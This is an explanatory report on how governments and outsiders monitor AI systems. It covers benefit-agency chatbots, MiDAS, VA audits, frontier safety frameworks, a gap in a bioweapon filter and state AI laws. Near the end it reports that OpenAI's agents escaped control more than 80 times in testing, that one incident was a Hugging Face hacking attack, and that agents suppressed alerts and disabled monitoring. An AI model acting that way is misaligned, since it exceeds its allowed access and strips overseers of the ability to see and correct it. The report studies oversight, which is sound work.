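Near misses provide more evidence. If a filter stops 99 out of every 100 attempted leaks, the same fault produces about two blocked attempts a month. The agency can notice a rise to ten long before anyone's address gets out. But a better filter also blocks and records more attempts, so staff should note when the filter changes.

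A count of reported errors also needs a denominator, the number of times the system was used. TechTarget reports that thousands of staff in the health service of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) used its two general-purpose AI chat tools, but that VA could not measure how widely they used them for clinical work. Ten reported errors would be a rate of 1% after 1,000 clinical uses but 0.001% after a million.

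### Targets that agencies set for themselves

Since 1993, the Government Performance and Results Act has required US federal agencies to set goals, measure their own results and report them. According to Ho and colleagues, agencies learned to choose goals they could reliably meet because their results were linked to budgets. Congress amended the law in 2010 to encourage managers to use the data, but later surveys by the Government Accountability Office found that managers' use of it had changed little.

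Ho and colleagues give the example of the Social Security Administration, which aimed to decide initial disability claims in an average of 164 days in 2023. It took 218 days, then set its 2025 goal at 215. This is not necessarily gaming, since a goal 54 days out of reach is of little use and 215 days may have been a realistic forecast. The more serious fault is that, in its plan, the agency relied on automation to speed up claims without saying how it would check the accuracy of the automated work.

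Measures can also leave out the main question. US Customs and Border Protection uses a system that flags travellers and cargo as possible threats. Its published measures included the system's uptime, the number of shipments examined, the value of drugs seized and the number of travellers denied boarding. The system was "over target" on all of them. None measured how often it wrongly flagged someone, and a system that flagged more innocent travellers might well have scored higher on denied boardings.

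The benefits agency can make the same mistake if it reports only how many conversations the assistant completes and how quickly. It should plan to publish the failure rate from the random sample beside those figures, and someone outside the team that bought the assistant should set the target.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency shows what can happen when nobody checks a system's accusations. In 2013 it contracted with Fast Enterprises for the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which used algorithms to detect fraud. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) reports that MiDAS wrongly accused more than 34,000 people between 2013 and 2015, though elsewhere the article puts the number at 40,000. The article also cites a false-positive rate of 93%, apparently the share of accusations that were wrong, and a $20 million class-action settlement.

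If 93% of the accusations were wrong, a small amount of monitoring would have revealed it. A reviewer who investigated ten accusations chosen at random would almost certainly have found that at least seven were wrong. Checking employers' records might have taken a day per accusation, so the review would have taken one person two weeks.

Kim and Kesari blame the contract's lack of any meaningful provision for independent performance audits. This probably mattered less than they suggest, because a state agency can usually re-examine its own decisions without a vendor's permission, and a right to audit helps only if somebody uses it. The replacement contract with Deloitte, projected to cost $78 million over ten years, had no such provision either.

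A count of fraud findings would have made MiDAS look successful. The reviewer has to sample the decisions that cause harm, and sample them separately if they are a small share of the total. For the benefits assistant, these are the conversations in which it tells people they do not qualify. Staff will correct a wrong "yes" when they reject the claim, but a person wrongly told "no" may never find out. The agency should add a monthly sample of those conversations to its plan.

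### What recent audits found

Audits from 2025 and 2026 suggest that many US agencies have not yet built basic systems for monitoring AI. The most direct evidence concerns the chat tools that VA clinicians used for patient care and notes. VA OIG's January 2026 memo, *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, warned of a potential risk to patients. MeriTalk's *VHA’s AI Use Poses Potential Patient Safety Risk, OIG Says* quotes the inspector general's finding that the health service had no "formal mechanism to identify, track, or resolve risks" from generative AI.

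VA OIG published the full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), in June. M-25-21 presumes that uses such as patient diagnosis and treatment are high-impact, but VA had not designated the chat tools as high-impact, according to Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026). FedScoop reports that a separate pilot of an AI tool for drafting clinical notes seemed to have more governance. The difference fits the concern about the benefits assistant, since staff can use a general-purpose tool for serious work without anyone formally deciding that they should.

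When the inspector general finished the analysis in February 2026, VA still had two months to document M-25-21's minimum practices. The inspector general recommended adding AI risks to the health service's existing patient-safety programmes and training staff to report AI-related events, and VA agreed. Using existing programmes is sensible because clinicians already know how to report a safety event, but the programmes will still need a figure for how much staff use the tools.

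Agencies need to list their AI systems before they can monitor them, and some have not done so reliably. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports GAO's finding that the Small Business Administration published none of the required AI inventories from 2021 to 2024. The agency published its first public inventory in March 2026, listing seven uses, all in early development. A January 2025 audit of the Department of Homeland Security, which Ho and colleagues cite, found that the department had no plan for carrying out its AI strategy.

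In a wider review, GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four large agencies and found that none systematically collected lessons from them. Officials said their policies did not require it. An agency that learns from experience that its contract needs better testing rights may therefore never tell other agencies. The 13 cases are not a representative sample, and GAO was studying procurement rather than the accuracy of the systems. All four agencies accepted its recommendations.

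### Long contracts

A weak monitoring clause can stay in force for years. Kim and Kesari examined more than 600 state AI contracts collected by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, and found that they lasted seven years on average, and some lasted a decade. In a separate analysis of 215 contracts from California, Florida and Utah, only 5.3% of provisions dealt with transparency, which includes audit rights and reporting.

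Over seven years, an integrator can replace the underlying model many times, so a buyer that tested only at launch could be relying on results for a model no longer in use. Rare faults also have time to appear. The one-in-a-million leak would probably not occur within two years, but it has about an 81% chance of occurring at least once in seven.

Kim and Kesari recommend shorter contracts, with renewal conditional on testing. Shorter contracts have drawbacks, since each new competition takes staff time and a change of supplier can interrupt the service. A long contract could achieve much the same result if it let the agency leave without penalty at fixed points when the failure rate is too high.

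The monthly readings also make the renewal decision easier. After two years, the benefits agency will have read 14,400 randomly drawn conversations. If 72 of them were failures, it would know the average failure rate to within about 0.12 percentage points, and the monthly figures would show whether the assistant was getting better or worse.

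## How governments and outsiders check a developer's own safety thresholds

The benefits agency sets the pass mark for its assistant, and the integrator cannot lower it after a month of poor results. For the most serious risks of an AI model, such as help with making biological weapons, the developer usually sets the threshold itself. It also runs most of the tests, decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and can change the threshold afterwards.

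Developers publish these thresholds in documents often called frontier safety frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, reports that Anthropic published the first in 2023 and that 11 other companies have followed. A typical framework names a dangerous ability and the safeguards the company must have in place once a model acquires it. A developer can change these terms without anyone else's consent, unlike a contractor, which needs the buyer's consent to change similar terms.

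### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind. The next version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge.

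Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could do the work of a top research team, Anthropic recommends that any developer make a strong argument that nobody, not even a state-backed group, is significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic itself promises security research, complete records of its AI development, tests of the model's behaviour and published reports, but it does not promise to make that argument.

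Anthropic still commits to delaying such models in some situations.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it thinks it has lost its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
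| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these covers the situation that led Anthropic to rewrite the policy, in which a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In April it added that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

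Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change, including that its tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards alone. Williams and Freund say the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger costly safeguards or a pause.

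Williams and Freund nevertheless worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. They also point out that the old pledge was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

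The argument from competition seems right about the pause, but it does not justify everything in the new policy. A company may lose its lead if it stops training, but it loses very little by letting outsiders check its reports. Williams and Freund suggest other low-burden commitments, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models.

### A threshold that kept changing

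Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Three of them changed the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

| Version | What counts as crossing the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | The model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | The model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
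| 3.1 (April 2026) | The same, but counting progress in AI capabilities and not researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI tools |

Version 2.2 also had a higher threshold, which Anthropic measured much as it does under version 3.0, so the February rewrite in effect removed the lower one. It also removed the duty to make a detailed safety case when a model crossed the lower threshold. The timing is awkward because two weeks earlier, on 10 February, Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

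Under the July wording, AI tools can greatly speed up progress without the threshold being crossed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI capabilities improve by 10 points a year and would improve by only four without AI tools. The tools make progress two and a half times as fast, but the threshold isn't crossed if progress was already 10 points a year before. Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, that it wants to capture the onset of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady trend may simply continue. The new wording gives a later warning, but it is easier for outsiders to check because they can measure the overall pace and cannot observe a world without AI tools.

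These changes do not prove that Anthropic redefined the threshold to avoid crossing it. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 although it had concluded that the threshold did not require one, and it keeps a public log of every revision. But a reader cannot tell whether a new definition is better or just more convenient. Like an integrator that redefines failure, Anthropic could report with each change whether its current models cross the threshold under the old definition as well as the new one.

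### Outside reviews and a missing filter

Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It must obtain an outside review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out a lot of important material. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and its leaders, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, judge the redactions. Since April the trust has also been able to request a review. Separately, an outside firm checks each year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether they made anything safer.

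Outside reviewers can reveal weak evidence behind a rating even when they agree with it, as a voluntary review of the February report shows. METR (2026), which had access to some non-public material, examined the section that rated the risk from automated research as very low and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey about use of the model that was too small and too coarse to show much, and its summary counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the rating because later evidence, including its own tests, supported it.

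The August report revealed a more serious problem, this time with contract workers. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) reports that from May 2025, a setting meant for internal use switched off the filters for biological weapons on the platforms where about 50,000 contract workers rated Claude's answers. The setting also stopped the filters from recording alerts. Outside firms had recruited and vetted these workers, and many of the firms could not have screened out even an unsophisticated bad actor. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic downgraded its February verdict after finding the gap.

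Anthropic later ran the conversations through Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 1,197. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's staff and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. People read the other 62 and found no clearly worrying misuse, though a handful could have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Anthropic raised its estimate of chemical and biological risk from very low to low but not negligible. It also said other unknown problems of this kind now seemed more likely.

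Someone could have caught this gap in the first month by sending a forbidden request through each platform that people use, including the contractors', and confirming that the filter blocked it and recorded an alert. This check is much simpler than a scorecard or a review of written procedures, neither of which would have found the gap easily, because the filter existed on paper.

Anthropic also judges its own progress on safety goals. One goal was to build an internal method for breaking its filters that did at least as well as the outsiders in its bug bounties. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The claim may well be true, but Anthropic chose the goal, compared its method with the outsiders' work and announced the result. It could have asked a few of the bounty hunters to judge the two sets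 of findings.

### OpenAI's Critical finding

A developer will sometimes declare that its own model has crossed a serious threshold, as OpenAI has done. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into levels, the highest being "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model at that level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

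OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked that evidence and the Hugging Face attack to more urgent work on containment and monitoring during training. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level.

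OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies of the model among the new restrictions. OpenAI reserved the most powerful cyber tools for a limited group. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that its safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse. ChatGPT users might then have to review the flagged action, while a task running through OpenAI's programming interface would stop.

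So the finding slowed OpenAI somewhat and made its product less convenient, which suggests that the threshold had some force, but it did not prevent the release. Under the April 2025 edition of the framework, OpenAI had to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. But OpenAI decides what is good enough and whether it has met that standard. Two days is also a short time for outsiders to object, although OpenAI had been strengthening its safeguards for several weeks. An authority that wanted to check the decision would need to see the safeguard standard, and the evidence that Astra met it, before the release.

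### Scoring companies on their promises

Outsiders who cannot inspect a developer can still compare its promises with its public record. In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments on outside testing and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Jennifer Wang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), wrote a detailed rubric for the commitments and scored 16 companies on conduct they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights.

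As with the framework scores described earlier, a zero may mean only that a company published nothing. It might have good reasons not to publish security details, since they can help thieves. The rubric therefore mainly measures disclosure, and it measures safety only to the extent that the two are correlated.

The Future of Life Institute's index, described in the first section, also depends mostly on what companies disclose, but it leaves more to its reviewers' judgement. They give letter grades, so they can mark down a company whose published plan is long but weak.

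While Anthropic's filter was missing, any scorecard would have given the company credit for having one. Once Anthropic had fixed the gap and described it publicly, a reviewer had new grounds for a lower grade, although the system had become safer. A scorecard that lowers grades for such admissions gives companies a reason to stop making them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) was initially sceptical of these reports but came to support them because Anthropic had revealed alarming things that it did not have to disclose.

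Scorecards could reduce the problem by giving each company two results, one for what it discloses and one for its verified conduct. If nobody has verified a company's conduct, the second result should be "unknown" instead of zero.

### What the laws let an authority check

A law can require a developer to publish its policy, follow that policy, let an outsider audit it, or meet a standard that someone else wrote. These duties give an authority very different powers, though much public discussion treats them as one.

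| Regime | Publish | Follow its own policy | Outside audit | Outside standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Mostly to the regulator | Yes, if the company signs the code | In some cases | In part |
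| White House Accord | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | No |

The California and New York laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and their heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's law is concerned with any single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The law fixes which risks a developer must address, but the developer still decides how much of that risk is acceptable and which test result should trigger more safeguards.

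Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own published framework. The state also protects whistleblowers, who are important because officials otherwise see mainly what the company chooses to write down. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California, while New York requires a report within 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred.

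A legal duty to follow one's own policy makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. Anthropic now keeps a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, separate from its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint by the critic Nathan Calvin that the framework is weaker than the policy and contains nothing binding on the models Anthropic uses internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, including its support for SB 53. Those sacrifices are evidence about the company's motives, but a state can enforce only what is in the legal document.

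A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, called DIGIT, will run the RAISE Act. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in funding, will help DIGIT review developers' frameworks and will independently evaluate advanced AI systems. The centre can evaluate unreleased models only if their developers give it access. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), these are quarterly under current guidance.

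Illinois adds the missing step, independent compliance audits. An auditor who tested every platform could have found something like Anthropic's missing filter. But a compliance audit only checks a developer against its own promises, so a company with an undemanding policy could pass easily. California's AB 1405, a 2026 law, creates a registry of AI auditors, which helps people find an auditor and complain about a bad one but does not by itself require developers to hire one.

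The EU goes furthest in checking developers' thresholds. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, regardless of their own policies. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The code of practice sets out steps for meeting the Act's general duties, and companies that sign it send their frameworks and model reports to the Commission's AI Office. The developer still proposes the level of risk it considers acceptable, but officials can examine the basis for that proposal and reject it.

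The White House Accord, which six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is much weaker. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but NDTV Profit reported at the time that the promises are not legally enforceable. A company that breaks them risks embarrassment, or perhaps losing a government contract.

None of this does much to protect the benefits agency, which still has to rely on its contract. Wrong advice to a claimant falls far below the scale of harm that the state laws address, and the agency's integrator does not become a frontier developer by building on someone else's model.

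### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and made misleading public statements about safety. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's choice of a flawed testing environment.

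California makes two claims against OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that its testing was a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Both rest on general laws that long predate SB 53. The claim about misleading statements is still a check on a developer's own promises, because the court would have to compare what OpenAI told the public with what it did.

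Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK explains that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI has published since July. In the coverage of late November, no court had ruled on any of the allegations.

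The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of that size. The total could be far larger if the court counted every customer misled by a false statement. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) notes that the suit would also force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. That order would probably matter more than the fines, since it would impose an outside standard that SB 53 lacks.

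Much of the state's case appears to draw on what OpenAI disclosed. Besides the 80 incidents, Bonta cites the company's October report that agents inside OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers may conclude that it is safer to investigate less or write less down. Penalties for failing to report counter that incentive, but New York's are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer that expected an honest report to cost it $50 million in court would not be swayed by these fines, even if it were certain to be caught. Courts and attorneys general could help by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for leniency.

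### New York's enforcement unit

The day after California sued, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the state's AI laws. The AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act from 1 January 2027. The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) describes the unit as apparently the first state enforcement team in the country to focus solely on AI.

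Under that law, the attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to file a required report or makes a false statement, according to the governor's announcement, *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety* (EIN Presswire). A missing report is easy to prove, but the office needs test records, technical staff and often a witness from inside the company to prove that a statement about a model's safety is false. James's office has already asked AI workers to submit complaints, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). In late November, about five weeks before the law takes effect, the enforcement unit was still hiring its lawyers.
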